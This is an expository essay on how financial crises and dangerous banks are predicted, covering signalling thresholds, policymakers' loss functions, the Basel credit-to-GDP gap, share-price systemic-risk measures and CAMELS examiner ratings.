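Many tests of such signs use the signalling method, which the economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart applied in 1999 to currency and banking crises. It needs an indicator (such as growth in lending), a threshold, and a window, the period after an alert in which a crisis must begin for the alert to count as correct. The researcher then sorts past quarters by whether the indicator was above the threshold and whether a crisis began within the window.

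The window means that nobody has to predict the date of a crisis. It also raises the base rate. If a crisis begins in 4% of years, a three-year window puts about 12% of quarters in the run-up to one.

In this invented example, a researcher has 400 quarters of data. Forty fall in the run-up to a crisis and the other 360 are calm.

| Threshold | Hits (of 40) | Misses (of 40) | False alarms (of 360) | Noise-to-signal ratio | Precision |
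|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 10 | 54 | 0.20 | 36% |
| Middle | 16 | 24 | 18 | 0.13 | 47% |
| High | 4 | 36 | 2 | 0.06 | 67% |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate. At the low threshold, the ratio is 15% divided by 75%, or 0.20. A lower ratio is better, and an indicator that went off at random would have a ratio of 1.

Researchers long used this ratio to choose thresholds as well as to compare indicators, but it is a poor way to choose thresholds. In the table it is lowest at the high threshold, which misses nine-tenths of the run-up quarters. Sarlin and von Schweinitz also note that where crises are rare, minimising the ratio can lead to a threshold that misses a large share of them. A common fix is to consider only thresholds that catch at least two-thirds of crises and pick the one with the lowest ratio. Setting the minimum at two-thirds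 is an implicit judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### Putting the policymaker's preferences into the threshold

Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, made that judgement explicit. They give the policymaker a number θ between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the policymaker dislikes misses, and define the loss from using an indicator as

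loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

Without the indicator, a policymaker can either never issue an alert, which gives a loss of θ, or issue one every quarter, which gives a loss of 1 − θ. Alessi and Detken measure an indicator's usefulness by how far its loss falls below the smaller of these two.

With θ at 0.5, the low threshold in the table gives a loss of 0.20, well below the 0.50 without the indicator. With θ at 0.2, the middle threshold is best, but its loss of 0.16 is only slightly below the 0.20 from never issuing an alert. With θ at 0.8, none of the three thresholds gives a lower loss than a permanent alert.

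A θ of 0.5 looks neutral, but it isn't. It gives equal weight to the two error rates, and the example has nine calm quarters for every run-up quarter. Missing one run-up quarter therefore counts as much as nine false alarms. Peter Sarlin proposed in 2013 that the loss should count individual errors instead, which brings in the base rate. Sarlin and von Schweinitz show that the two versions always choose the same threshold if θ is converted properly. With μ for the weight on a single miss, 1 − μ for the weight on a single false alarm and b for the base rate, the conversion is

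θ = μb / (μb + (1 − μ)(1 − b))

So a policymaker whose view of the two errors never changes must still change θ whenever the estimated frequency of crises changes.

The best threshold is easier to find by comparing the hits and false alarms that each step down adds. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 12 hits and 16 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 16/12, or about 1.3, times as bad as a false alarm. Repeating this calculation for every step shows which threshold is best for any relative badness of misses and false alarms.

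| How many times as bad a miss is | Same range in θ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.05 | Never issue an alert |
| 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.05 to 0.13 | High threshold |
| 1.3 to 2.6 | 0.13 to 0.22 | Middle threshold |
| 2.6 to 31 | 0.22 to 0.77 | Low threshold |
| Above 31 | Above 0.77 | Permanent alert |

Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, objected that Sarlin's version is not robust to small changes in the preference parameter, μ, and is hard to use for policy. For example, raising μ from 0.95 to 0.99 means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 19 times. This seems to be a problem of scale more than of principle, and a policymaker could avoid it by stating the ratio itself.

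In the working-paper version of their study, written during the 2007–09 crisis, Alessi and Detken thought a θ below 0.5 was realistic for central bankers, though they acknowledged that the crisis might have raised it. A central bank that misses a boom can still soften the bust with low interest rates and emergency lending, but one that ends a boom on a false alarm faces public anger. These reasons concern the central banker's position at least as much as society's losses, and the two can call for different thresholds.

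### From the credit gap to bank capital

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) turned one indicator into a rule of thumb for setting the buffer. The buffer is extra capital that a national authority can require banks to have during a credit boom and release in a downturn. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses. The buffer normally ranges from zero to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts a bank's loans and investments in proportion to their risk.

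The calculation begins with all debt owed by households and non-financial businesses, whoever lent it, as a percentage of annual GDP. The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between this ratio and its long-term trend, in percentage points. The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool for drawing a smooth line through an economic series. Writing c for the ratio and m for the trend, the filter chooses the trend that minimises

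Σ(c(t) − m(t))² + λ Σ[(m(t+1) − m(t)) − (m(t) − m(t−1))]²

The first sum grows as the trend moves further from the data, and the second grows as the trend's slope changes more sharply. A higher λ gives a straighter trend. The Basel Committee set λ at 400,000, which suits credit cycles about four times as long as ordinary business cycles. The filter calculates each quarter's trend using only data up to that quarter, because an authority would have had no later data at the time.

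The guide gives a buffer of zero while the gap is 2 points or less and the maximum once it reaches 10. In between, the buffer rises in a straight line. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* writes this as

buffer = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

A gap of 6 points, for example, gives a buffer of 1.25%.

In past data for Britain, the gap passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis. It was then 2.8 points, which under the rule meant a buffer of about 0.25%. It reached 10 points in the third quarter of 2006. Since banks get up to 12 months to raise the money, the full 2.5% might have taken effect only as the crisis began. The gap kept growing until early 2009, when it was nearly 24 points, partly because GDP was falling. An authority that followed the rule mechanically would have kept the buffer at its maximum through the worst of the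 slump. The Bundesbank partly corrects for falling GDP by carrying over the previous quarter's guide when inflation-adjusted GDP is lower than a year earlier.

The Basel Committee set the lower threshold, 2, low enough for the gap to cross it two or three years before a crisis, but high enough that banks would need no extra capital in normal times. It set the upper threshold, 10, low enough for the buffer to be at its maximum before major crises such as Japan's in the 1990s. National authorities must publish the guide based on these common thresholds, but may depart from it if they explain why. The Committee expects them to use judgement because the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times".

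### How often the gap is wrong

Economists have tested the gap against 36 banking crises, mostly in richer economies, using a three-year window. The table gives the results for four thresholds, including the two in the Basel guide.

| Gap threshold (points) | Crises caught (of 36) | Calm quarters with a false alarm | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 38% | 0.43 |
| 6 | 27 | 21% | 0.28 |
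| 10 | 24 | 11% | 0.16 |
| 14 | 15 | 5% | 0.13 |

No other indicator in the comparison caught two-thirds of crises with such a low ratio. The ratio was about 0.6 for GDP growth. It was above 0.7 for bank profits, because banks look healthy in almost any boom.

These error rates are modest by the standards of economics, but they still leave many false alarms. With one crisis every 20 to 25 years, only 12 to 15% of quarters fall in the three-year run-up to a crisis. If the gap stayed above the threshold throughout the run-up to every crisis it caught, about half of the alerts would be correct at a threshold of 10 points and a little over a quarter at 2 points. The real shares are lower because the gap crosses the threshold partway through some run-ups.

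In a Basel Committee table of 24 crises, the gap averaged more than 2 points in the year before 19 of them. One of the misses was Germany in 2007, where credit was 11 points below its trend. German banks had run into trouble through their holdings abroad, and the gap measures only debt within Germany.

The gap is also hard to measure in real time, because it depends on an estimated trend. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US gap as it would have been calculated at the time with the gap calculated from all the data up to 2010. The two typically differed by about as much as the gap itself. Revisions to the data explained little of the difference. The main cause was that a trend is least certain at its latest point, when nobody yet knows whether a rise in debt will last or reverse.

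They then supposed that regulators would act whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its past range. Across the various ways of calculating the trend, later data confirmed the alert no more than 40% of the time. The Basel version was among the more stable, but it too gave alerts in the early 2000s that later data did not support.

Edge and Meisenzahl estimated what acting on those alerts would have cost. In late 2001, US banks would have been between $2.1 billion and $58.8 billion short of capital. The lower figure assumes a buffer of 0.5%, and the higher figure assumes a buffer of 2% and that banks choose to hold a further 1% for safety. They cite an estimate that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of capital they lack. At that rate, the larger shortfall would have reduced lending by about $109 billion when the economy was just emerging from a recession. Edge and Meisenzahl expected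 interest rates on loans to rise only modestly.

*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many objections to the gap have merit but argues that some misinterpret the buffer's purpose and the gap's role. The gap is supposed to precede crises, and it can do so even if the trend it relies on differs from one calculated years later. The test on 36 crises used the trend as it would have looked at the time, so its error rates already include any errors caused by this difference.

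Whether the American alerts were false alarms also depends on the window used to judge them. In the Basel Committee's figures, the US gap averaged more than 7 points in every year from 2001 to 2007. An alert in 2003 counts as false under a three-year window but correct under a five-year one. A regulator who had imposed a buffer that year and kept it would have had well-capitalised banks when the crisis came.

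A more serious flaw is that the trend gradually rises during a credit boom. Britain's trend rose from 120% of GDP at the end of 2003 to 150% in mid-2009, so a level of debt that would have set off an alert before the crisis would look normal after it.

### Are there enough crises to learn from?

Later work found a larger gap by adding asset prices. Greenwood and colleagues studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. When business debt and share prices, or household debt and house prices, had both grown unusually fast over three years, the probability of a crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times. Crises are therefore predictable in the sense that matters for the cost rule, because their probability varies widely and policymakers can observe some of the factors it varies with.

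Machine-learning models might give better warnings, because they can combine dozens of series and allow the effect of one to depend on another. For instance, debt growth might be dangerous only when house prices are also high. A footnote in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) cites three studies from 2021 to 2024, led by Jérémy Fouliard, Klaus-Peter Hellwig and Tsendsuren Batsuuri, as evidence that AI can give more precise signals of coming crises. The main text cites the same studies for the narrower point that AI helps to identify stress and to analyse crises afterwards. It then concludes that AI "will not be very helpful in predicting and preventing crises".

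The footnote reconciles the two by adding that the advantage may not extend to unprecedented crises. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that every crisis is unique in its details, and that records of past crises cannot show how future politicians and regulators will respond to stress. Those officials often keep their intentions vague on purpose, and may not know what they would do.

There are too few crises to measure an indicator's accuracy precisely. An indicator that catches 24 out of 36 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 50% to 80%, even if the 36 crises are independent. Small samples can also make an indicator look better than it is. On a set of 18 crises with complete data, growth in the money supply had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.16, almost as good as the credit gap's. On 40 crises, its ratio rose above 0.5, while the credit gap's ratio hardly changed.

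Trying many indicators makes such accidents more likely. Alessi and Detken tested 89 indicators in 18 rich countries. They predicted costly booms in share and property prices instead of banking crises, so as to have enough events, but still had only 24. If 89 worthless indicators each had an even chance of being right on each event, about one would be right on 18 or more of the 24. A machine-learning model in effect tries many thousands of combinations of indicators.

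The two best indicators in the study up to 2002 were worldwide measures of private credit and a narrow form of money, each relative to trend. In the boom of 2005 to 2007, the credit measure gave persistent alerts, but the money measure gave none.

The claim that crises are too different from one another is weaker. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say that the same three vulnerabilities lie behind all crises: excessive borrowing, a rush for safe and easily sold assets under stress, and a system too opaque for anyone to see who is at risk. The credit gap measures the first of these, which is probably why a single series could rise before crises as different as Finland's in 1991 and Ireland's in 2008. It doesn't show what will set off a crisis, when it will start, or which banks will fail (a question for other measures). The German case supports the sceptics, because the excessive borrowing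 took place in another country.

The paper, revised in July 2025, is now partly out of date on AI. It states that neural networks, however sophisticated, cannot learn what is not in a dataset. Current models can reason through problems that nobody had solved when they were trained, so a model might work out from balance sheets and contracts how a new kind of crisis could unfold. The paper's points about evidence still hold. A better model does not add crises to the historical record, so finding out how often its warnings are false still means waiting for events. Testing on past crises has also become harder, because a language model that has read about 2008 cannot forecast it fairly, and a good score may reflect memory.

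### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose ten banking crises would occur if governments did nothing. An indicator gives an alert before eight of them and also gives 12 false alarms, so its detection rate is 80% and its precision is 40%. Now suppose governments act on all 20 alerts and prevent four of the eight crises. The record will contain six crises, four of them after an alert, and 16 alerts with no crisis. Acting on the alerts has lowered the indicator's measured detection rate to 67% and its measured precision to 20%, although the indicator is as good as before.

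If a researcher fits a model to this record, the model will estimate the risk of a crisis after rapid credit growth at half of what it would be if nobody responded. Authorities who rely on that estimate will raise their alert thresholds and withdraw the protection that reduced the number of crises in the record.

Alessi and Detken saw that a central banker who acts on a correct alert and averts a bust may still face criticism for having kept money too tight, because no one can observe the bust that didn't happen. This can weaken the incentive to act. Uncertainty about what would have happened can also protect a bad indicator, since its defenders can claim that every false alarm was a crisis averted.

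This is probably a minor problem for the error rates above, because most of the data come from before 2010, when no authority could have responded with this buffer. It will matter more for data collected since. Researchers can reduce it by comparing countries that had similar credit booms but responded differently, and by counting bank losses as well as outright crises. For example, Germany's gap in the late 1990s was large enough to call for a buffer, and it counts as a false alarm in the statistics because no full crisis followed. But the Basel Committee points out that German banks came under severe strain in the early 2000s, when extra capital would have been useful.

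### A buffer for normal times

Authorities can also rely less on alerts by making banks hold extra capital even when risks look neither high nor low. Many now set this requirement, called a positive neutral buffer. It reverses the 2010 condition that banks should need no extra capital in normal times. By November 2024, enough authorities had adopted the practice for the Basel Committee to publish a report on their different approaches, according to a law firm's notice, A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024).

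A standing buffer is equivalent to the permanent alert in the last row of the earlier table, but with a milder response. The case for it is strongest when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the cost rule justifies acting whenever the probability of a crisis is above about 2%. Greenwood and colleagues found a probability of 7% even in normal times. A standing buffer also helps against shocks unrelated to credit, such as a pandemic.

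Banks and their borrowers pay for this all the time, not only during alerts. Shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders do, so a bank that replaces debt with capital has higher funding costs, some of which it may pass on. If capital costs five percentage points a year more than debt, a 1% buffer adds about five cents a year to the cost of each $100 of risk-weighted lending. This is small for one loan, but it applies to every loan in the country. The first increase may also reduce lending while banks build up the capital.

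The error rates allow a rough comparison between a permanent 1% buffer and the Basel guide. In calm quarters, the gap is above 10 points 11% of the time and above 2 points 38% of the time, so the guide's average buffer in those quarters is between about 0.3% and just under 1%. A permanent 1% buffer would require banks to hold more capital than that in calm periods. But it would have given them something to draw on in the four crises out of 36 that the gap missed even at 2 points. In the 24 crises where the gap passed 10 points, banks would have had less than the guide's 2.5%, unless the authority had also raised the buffer as the boom grew.

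The gap uses national totals, which no single bank can easily manipulate, so calculating it doesn't require intrusive monitoring of a bank's individual decisions. In their 2023 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann warned that such monitoring might reduce desirable risk-taking. Here any such loss would come from the capital requirement, which makes sound loans more expensive as well as reckless ones.

Even with a standing buffer, the authority must decide when to release the capital, because banks can't use it freely until then. The indicators for timing the release are worse than those for detecting the boom. Credit growth fell below 8% at the start of only 43% of crises, though this signal gave few false alarms. The extra interest that companies pay to borrow rose above two percentage points in three of the four crises with data, but it did so almost as readily when there was no crisis, including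 in Canada and Australia in 2007. The release decision is easier in one respect, because the authority has to recognise losses that have begun, which its own examiners can see in the banks' accounts, instead of predicting them three years ahead.

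## Share prices as a measure of which banks endanger the system

The credit gap may show that trouble is building in a country, but it does not identify the banks that would spread it. After the 2008 crisis, economists tried to identify these banks from share prices, which are public, change daily and reflect what investors expect as well as what banks report. A regulator with a good enough measure could require extra capital only from the dangerous banks. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015), in *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, tested two of the best-known measures and found them too unreliable for this purpose.

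### What the measures estimate

Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is the average return on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of days for the stock market. Over five years, which contain about 1,260 trading days, that is an average of about 63 days. If a bank's shares fell by 4% on average on those days, its MES is a loss of 4%.

CoVaR measures how much the financial sector's value at risk rises when a particular bank's shares fall sharply. Value at risk here is the loss that a portfolio exceeds on only 1% of days. If the sector's value at risk is 3% when the bank's shares have a typical day and 5% when they have one of their worst 1% of days, the bank's score is the difference, two percentage points. Five years contain only about 13 days that bad, so a statistical model has to estimate the relationship from very few extreme cases.

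Neither score shows that a bank causes harm. Two banks' shares may fall together because trouble at one spreads to the other, or because both made the same kind of loan. In *Systemic Risk Measures*, Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2025) acknowledge that these explanations are hard to tell apart. Acharya helped to develop MES and Brunnermeier helped to develop CoVaR, so both have a stake in the question.

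### How much the rankings depend on chance

Danielsson and colleagues assumed that both measures are right in principle and asked how much chance affects the scores. For each year, they took five years of daily share returns for the 200 largest US financial firms and assumed that the 20 riskiest endanger the system. They then built a new five-year history by drawing blocks of about 40 consecutive days at random from the real one. Each block kept all the firms' returns for the same days together, which preserved the links between them. They scored and ranked the firms on this history, and repeated the process 1,000 times. If a firm ranked in the top 20 in 700 of the histories, they gave it a 70% probability of being dangerous.

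A firm counted as proven dangerous if its probability of being dangerous was at least 90%. The table shows average results for 1978 to 2012, including two cases with a different number of dangerous firms.

| Firms assumed dangerous (of 200) | Proven dangerous by MES | Proven dangerous by CoVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1% |
| 20 | 39% | 6% |
| 50 | 54% | 21% |

In the main case, MES identifies about eight of the 20 dangerous firms and CoVaR about one, so they miss 61% and 94%.

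The paper assumes for simplicity that there are no false alarms, but its method implies a limit on them. Each of the eight firms convicted using MES has at most a 10% chance of being safe, so the expected number of safe firms among them is below one, a false-alarm rate of less than 0.5% of the 180 safe firms. A regulator who charged the 20 firms with the highest scores would raise more false alarms. Each dangerous firm missed would leave a place for a safe one, so there would be as many false alarms as missed threats.

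*Dealing with Systemic Risk When We Measure It Badly* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reports how wide the ranges are for 92 large US financial firms in 2003–06 and 77 in 2007–10. The plausible range for a firm was the middle 95% of its simulated scores. On average, the top of the range was about twice the bottom for MES and three times the bottom for CoVaR. If capital requirements were proportional to the scores, chance alone could double or triple the capital a bank had to hold. A firm's range also spanned, on average, about half of the ranking for MES and between 70% and 84% of it for CoVaR, so a bank that CoVaR placed among the safest could be one of the most dangerous.

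That version also reported that the rankings from two simulated histories were essentially unrelated. The 2015 paper omits this finding, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. If the rankings were unrelated, every firm would rank in the top 20 in about 10% of histories, and none would reach 90%. MES is noisy but contains some information.

### Does a regulator need proof?

The 90% standard comes from criminal law. In a 1982 survey, most US federal judges took "beyond a reasonable doubt" to mean a probability of at least 90%. Danielsson and colleagues compare targeted capital requirements to the film *Minority Report*, in which police lock people up for crimes that psychics say they are about to commit. They argue that a bank required to hold more capital than its rivals is at a disadvantage and will challenge the decision. The insurer MetLife sued in 2015 after US regulators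 designated it as systemically important. Regulators don't need such proof for a requirement that applies to every bank, because it doesn't single any bank out.

But extra capital is a precaution, and the cost rule from the first section allows precautions on much weaker evidence. Under that rule, a 90% cut-off makes sense only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. The paper's own cost figures, which come from the Basel Committee, point the other way. If all the dangerous banks hold little capital, the expected cost of crises is 2.64% of economic output a year. Raising every bank's capital ratio to 15% would practically eliminate crises, at a cost of 0.72% of output a year. If one bank in ten is dangerous and the banks are otherwise alike, extra capital for a bank is worth its cost when the probability that it is dangerous satisfies

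p > 0.10 × 0.72 / 2.64 = 2.7%

This makes a miss about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off stays between about 0.5% and 13.5% across all the paper's combinations of higher and lower costs for crises and capital.

If one bank in ten is dangerous, a bank the regulator knows nothing about has a 10% probability of being dangerous, which is above the 2.7% threshold. On these figures, the regulator should require extra capital from every bank that cannot use a model to show that it is safe.

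Danielsson and colleagues are not arguing for leaving banks alone. They conclude that a high requirement for all banks would be better than a targeted one unless the measure could prove at least 75% of the dangerous banks guilty. Their formula gives these annual costs, including both crises and capital:

| Policy | Cost (% of output a year) |
|---|---|
| No extra capital | 2.64 |
| Extra capital for banks that CoVaR proves dangerous | 2.47 |
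| Extra capital for banks that MES proves dangerous | 1.65 |
| Extra capital for all banks | 0.72 |

Targeting does so badly here largely because of the 90% standard. A lower standard would catch more of the dangerous banks but would also mean charging more of the safe ones.

The legal argument for the standard is also weaker than it looks. In 2016 a federal court overturned MetLife's designation, partly because the regulators had not considered the cost to the company. The court was asking them to weigh costs against benefits, which they could do with the cost rule, without being 90% certain.

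False alarms may do more harm than these figures reflect, which is a better reason for caution. In the model in the August 2012 version, a high capital requirement drives cautious banks into riskier business because safe business is no longer profitable. A false alarm then creates a new danger. The model assumes this effect rather than measuring it, but if the effect is large, the cut-off should be well above 2.7%.

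### Why measured risk is low before a crisis

The simulations cover only errors caused by too little data. A more fundamental problem is that the data may contain no sign of the danger.

Economists distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from outside the financial system, such as from a pandemic or a war, from endogenous risk, which participants create by reacting to events and to one another. Suppose ten funds each own $100 million of shares, and each has a rule that its value at risk must not exceed $3 million. While value at risk is 3% of the portfolio, they can keep all their shares. Bad news from abroad, an exogenous shock, then raises it to 4%, so each fund may hold only $75 million, and together they sell $250 million. The sales push prices down and make them more volatile. If value at risk rises to 5% as a result, the limit falls to $60 million and the funds must sell again. This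 second round of selling is endogenous, because the funds caused it themselves by each following a sensible rule. As Danielsson and colleagues note in a February 2012 draft, theoretical work by Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand shows how such interactions can turn an outside shock into a crisis.

In calm years the same rule allows the funds to buy more, often with borrowed money, because lower volatility reduces measured risk. Measured risk can therefore be lowest when the funds' positions are largest and a forced sale would do the most damage. Acharya and colleagues find this pattern, known as the volatility paradox, in their own measures. CoVaR, for example, was at its lowest just before the Great Depression. Measures that include a bank's debts do better here, because heavy borrowing tends to come before volatile periods.

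Reshuffling past days cannot correct for this, because if the past five years contain no forced sale, none of the 1,000 simulated histories will either. So the true error rates are probably higher than those Danielsson and colleagues report.

Using a measure to set capital requirements would also change what it measures. This is another case of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s about money supply targets. A bank that wanted a better MES could buy insurance against moderate market falls and pay for it by selling insurance against a crash. Its MES would improve because its shares would fall less on the 63 worst days of an ordinary five-year period, but it would lose more than before in a crash.

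Acharya and colleagues use Goodhart's law to argue for share prices, because a bank can manipulate its accounts more easily than it can manipulate investors' opinion of it. Before 2008, regulatory capital ratios made banks look well protected when they were not. The criticism of accounts is fair, but nobody has tested share-price measures in the same way. Regulators have not based capital requirements on them, so banks have had little reason to improve their scores.

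### How the measures have performed

Defenders of the measures mainly answer that critics expect the wrong thing of them. Acharya and colleagues test whether scores from the quarter before a period of financial stress show which firms will suffer most once it begins; they do not try to predict crises. Across 21 such periods in the United States, from the early 1900s to 2023, firms with worse scores generally had more volatile shares and lower returns. Banks with worse scores also tended to lend less and earn less.

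These relationships are statistically solid but weak, so a regulator could learn little about an individual bank from them. Even the best combination of a share-price measure with leverage (a bank's assets relative to the market value of its shares) explained only about 4% of the differences in volatility between banks within a period, and 1% of the differences in returns.

The results are clearer for predicting bank failures. An earlier version, Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024), covers 51 failures among 1,131 listed banks since 1959. The table shows how often each measure ranked a bank that would fail within a year above one that would not, where random ranking would score 50%.

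| Measure | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| CoVaR | 57% |
| MES | 65% |
| Shareholders' funds in the bank's accounts, relative to assets | 82% |
| Leverage at market prices | 89% |
| SRISK | 91% |

SRISK estimates how much capital a bank would lack if the stock market fell by 40% in six months. Suppose a bank has debts of $90 billion and shares worth $10 billion, and the shares would lose half their value in such a fall. The bank would be left with $5 billion of capital and $95 billion of assets. With an assumed capital requirement of 8% of assets, it would need $7.6 billion, so its shortfall would be $2.6 billion.

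Most of SRISK's success comes from leverage, a simple ratio from the accounts that does nearly as well alone and beats both MES and CoVaR. The comparison is a little unfair to CoVaR, which is meant to measure how much a bank's trouble affects others, not whether the bank will fail. But no one can observe that effect directly, so a fairer test is hard to devise.

Even 91% leaves many false alarms. The study uses 33,250 readings, of which at most about 200 come from the last year before a failure. If the scores follow bell curves like those in the first section, an SRISK threshold that catches 80% of these pre-failure readings has a precision of about 3%. An alarm with that precision might justify a closer look at a bank, but it would hardly justify a public designation.

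Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic all failed in the spring of 2023, but Acharya and colleagues pool them with earlier failures, so their results do not show whether the measures singled out these three. CoVaR may not have helped, because it was informative in severe crises and 2023 was the second mildest of the 21 periods, measured by the rise in companies' borrowing costs. For a period that mild, the estimates imply that banks with worse CoVaR scores would have had slightly less volatile shares, the opposite of what the measure should show.

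Ahmed and King found unusual losses on US bank shares shortly before regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, the first bank to fail, and larger losses when the failures came. But Acharya and colleagues calculate their scores from ten years of weekly returns, so a bad week is one reading in about 520. This makes the scores stable enough for setting capital requirements but too slow to warn of a bank run.

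### How regulators choose systemically important banks

When the Basel Committee designed its selection method in 2011, it judged models of this kind too new and not robust enough. It chose instead to score banks using data they report about themselves. The score is a bank's average share of the total for the world's large banks in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial institutions, complexity, cross-border business, and how hard its services would be to replace. A bank that scores above 1.3% joins a published list and must hold extra capital, from 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Supervisors can also add a bank on their own judgement.

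This method estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. It avoids the sampling error in MES and CoVaR but is still subject to Goodhart's law, as some banks shrank their balance sheets just before the year-end date on which the score was based. In 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

The method can also miss smaller banks that endanger the system. Using share prices may not solve this, because the common market-based measures also depend mainly on size, according to *Systemic Risk and Bank Size*, a study of US and European banks from 2004 to 2012. Northern Rock, the British mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007, is the paper's example of a smaller bank that posed a serious threat. Adjusting the measures for size often made them better at predicting which banks would get into difficulty in 2007–09.

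Silicon Valley Bank was not on the global list either, although its parent company published the same kind of data. Two weeks after the bank failed, *The Fall of Silicon Valley Bank* (Donohue, Feierstein and Crane, 2023) used those data to compare it with US banks of similar size. By then the US authorities had declared the failure a risk to the whole financial system and guaranteed all the bank's deposits.

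## Bank examiners' ratings: how accurate they are and what strictness costs

Investors judge a bank mostly from its published accounts. Government examiners can also read its loan files and question its managers, so their record shows how much false alarms and misses fall when monitoring is closer. US examiners sum up their findings in a CAMELS rating, a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) that only the bank and its regulators may see. Economists with access to these ratings have compared them with later bank failures and measured how examiners' strictness affects lending. The lending research tests Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that intrusive monitoring would reduce desirable risk-taking.

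### How an examination produces a rating

US law requires an examination at each bank's offices every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. A lead examiner and a team read internal documents, review the loans and meet the managers. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, report that an examination takes a month on average. In the year before it fails, a bank gets about two examinations, averaging 51 days each.

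The team scores six components, known by their initials as CAMELS, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst): capital, asset quality (chiefly whether borrowers are repaying their loans), management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank could meet sudden withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. The lead examiner then gives the bank an overall rating on the same scale, using written descriptions of each rating rather than a formula. A bank rated 2, for instance, should be fundamentally sound and generally have no component worse than 3.

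The most important threshold for a bank is between ratings of 2 and 3. Regulators treat a bank rated 1 or 2 as healthy, while a rating of 3 or worse brings closer supervision and possibly sanctions. The rating also affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance, whether it can borrow from the Federal Reserve in an emergency, and whether it may open branches or merge. The same examiner assesses the bank's condition and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Examiners can also send a bank formal warnings without changing its rating.

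### How well the ratings predict failure

Correia and colleagues compared the ratings of about 10,000 commercial banks from 2000 to 2023 with the failures of about 550 of them. On average, a bank had about a 0.29% chance, or one in 345, of failing within a year. The table counts each bank's current rating once a quarter, and the chances of failure are approximate.

| Rating | Official meaning | Share of all ratings | Share in the last year before failure | Chance of failure within a year |
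|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect | 32% | 1% | Near zero |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound | 57% | 6% | Near zero |
| 3 | Some concern, but failure unlikely | 7% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | Failure a distinct possibility | 2% | 17% | 2% |
| 5 | Failure highly probable | 1% | 70% | 19% |

If a rating of 3 or worse counts as an alert, examiners flagged 93% of failing banks in the year before they failed. They also flagged about 10% of surviving banks, so only about 3% of the alerts came within a year of a failure. If only a 5 counts, they flagged 70% of failing banks and about 1% of surviving banks, and about 19% of the alerts came within a year of a failure.

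A precision of 19% justifies action if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. For a bank rated 4, a miss would have to be about 50 times as bad. Despite the official wording of the 5 rating, about 70% of banks rated 5 had not failed three years later. Some of them probably survived because regulators made them raise capital or find a buyer.

Ratings and figures from the banks' accounts predict failures better together than either does alone. Correia and colleagues set thresholds strict enough to catch only one failure in ten and tested them on years not used to fit the models. Precision was 28% for ratings, 30% for accounts and 50% for the two together. As with the intrusion alarms, a second test helps when its errors differ from those of the first.

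The ratings are much worse at predicting failures further ahead. The next table shows how often each method ranked a bank that would fail as riskier than one that would not. The accounts column combines profits, sources of funding and loan growth.

| Time until failure | Ratings | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 96% | 94% |
| Two to three years | 76% | 83% |
| Four to five years | 66% | 78% |

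For predicting failures four to five years ahead, loan growth alone scores 74%, better than the ratings. The banks whose loans had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail over the next five, but their ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. Between 2000 and 2007, as credit boomed, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed unusually low.

Examiners may have overlooked the danger, as bank investors did. Correia and colleagues suggest another possibility, that false alarms based on loan growth have especially bad consequences. An examiner who marks down a fast-growing bank is restraining a business that looks successful, and its owners and their political allies will object. In terms of the cost rule, examiners may face a high F during a boom and set their thresholds accordingly.

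### Do examiners foresee failure or record it?

High accuracy in predicting bank failures one year ahead may not mean much. In *Supervising Failing Banks & Bank Supervision as Information Production*, a commentary on two studies of ratings, Tomy argues that an examiner may wait to give a 5 until outside signals have made it obvious that the bank will fail, which would protect the examiner's reputation. Tomy also calls prediction one year ahead a low bar, since simple accounting ratios have long been able to do it. The Altman Z-score, a formula that combines a few of these ratios, predicts company bankruptcies a year ahead with 95% accuracy.

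The figures above support much of this objection, because accounts alone do nearly as well as ratings in the last year. Regulators also decide when to close a failing bank. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 happened on a Friday, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, prefers to close banks. A rating of 5 shortly before a closure may therefore reflect a decision regulators have nearly made, rather than a forecast of something outside their control.

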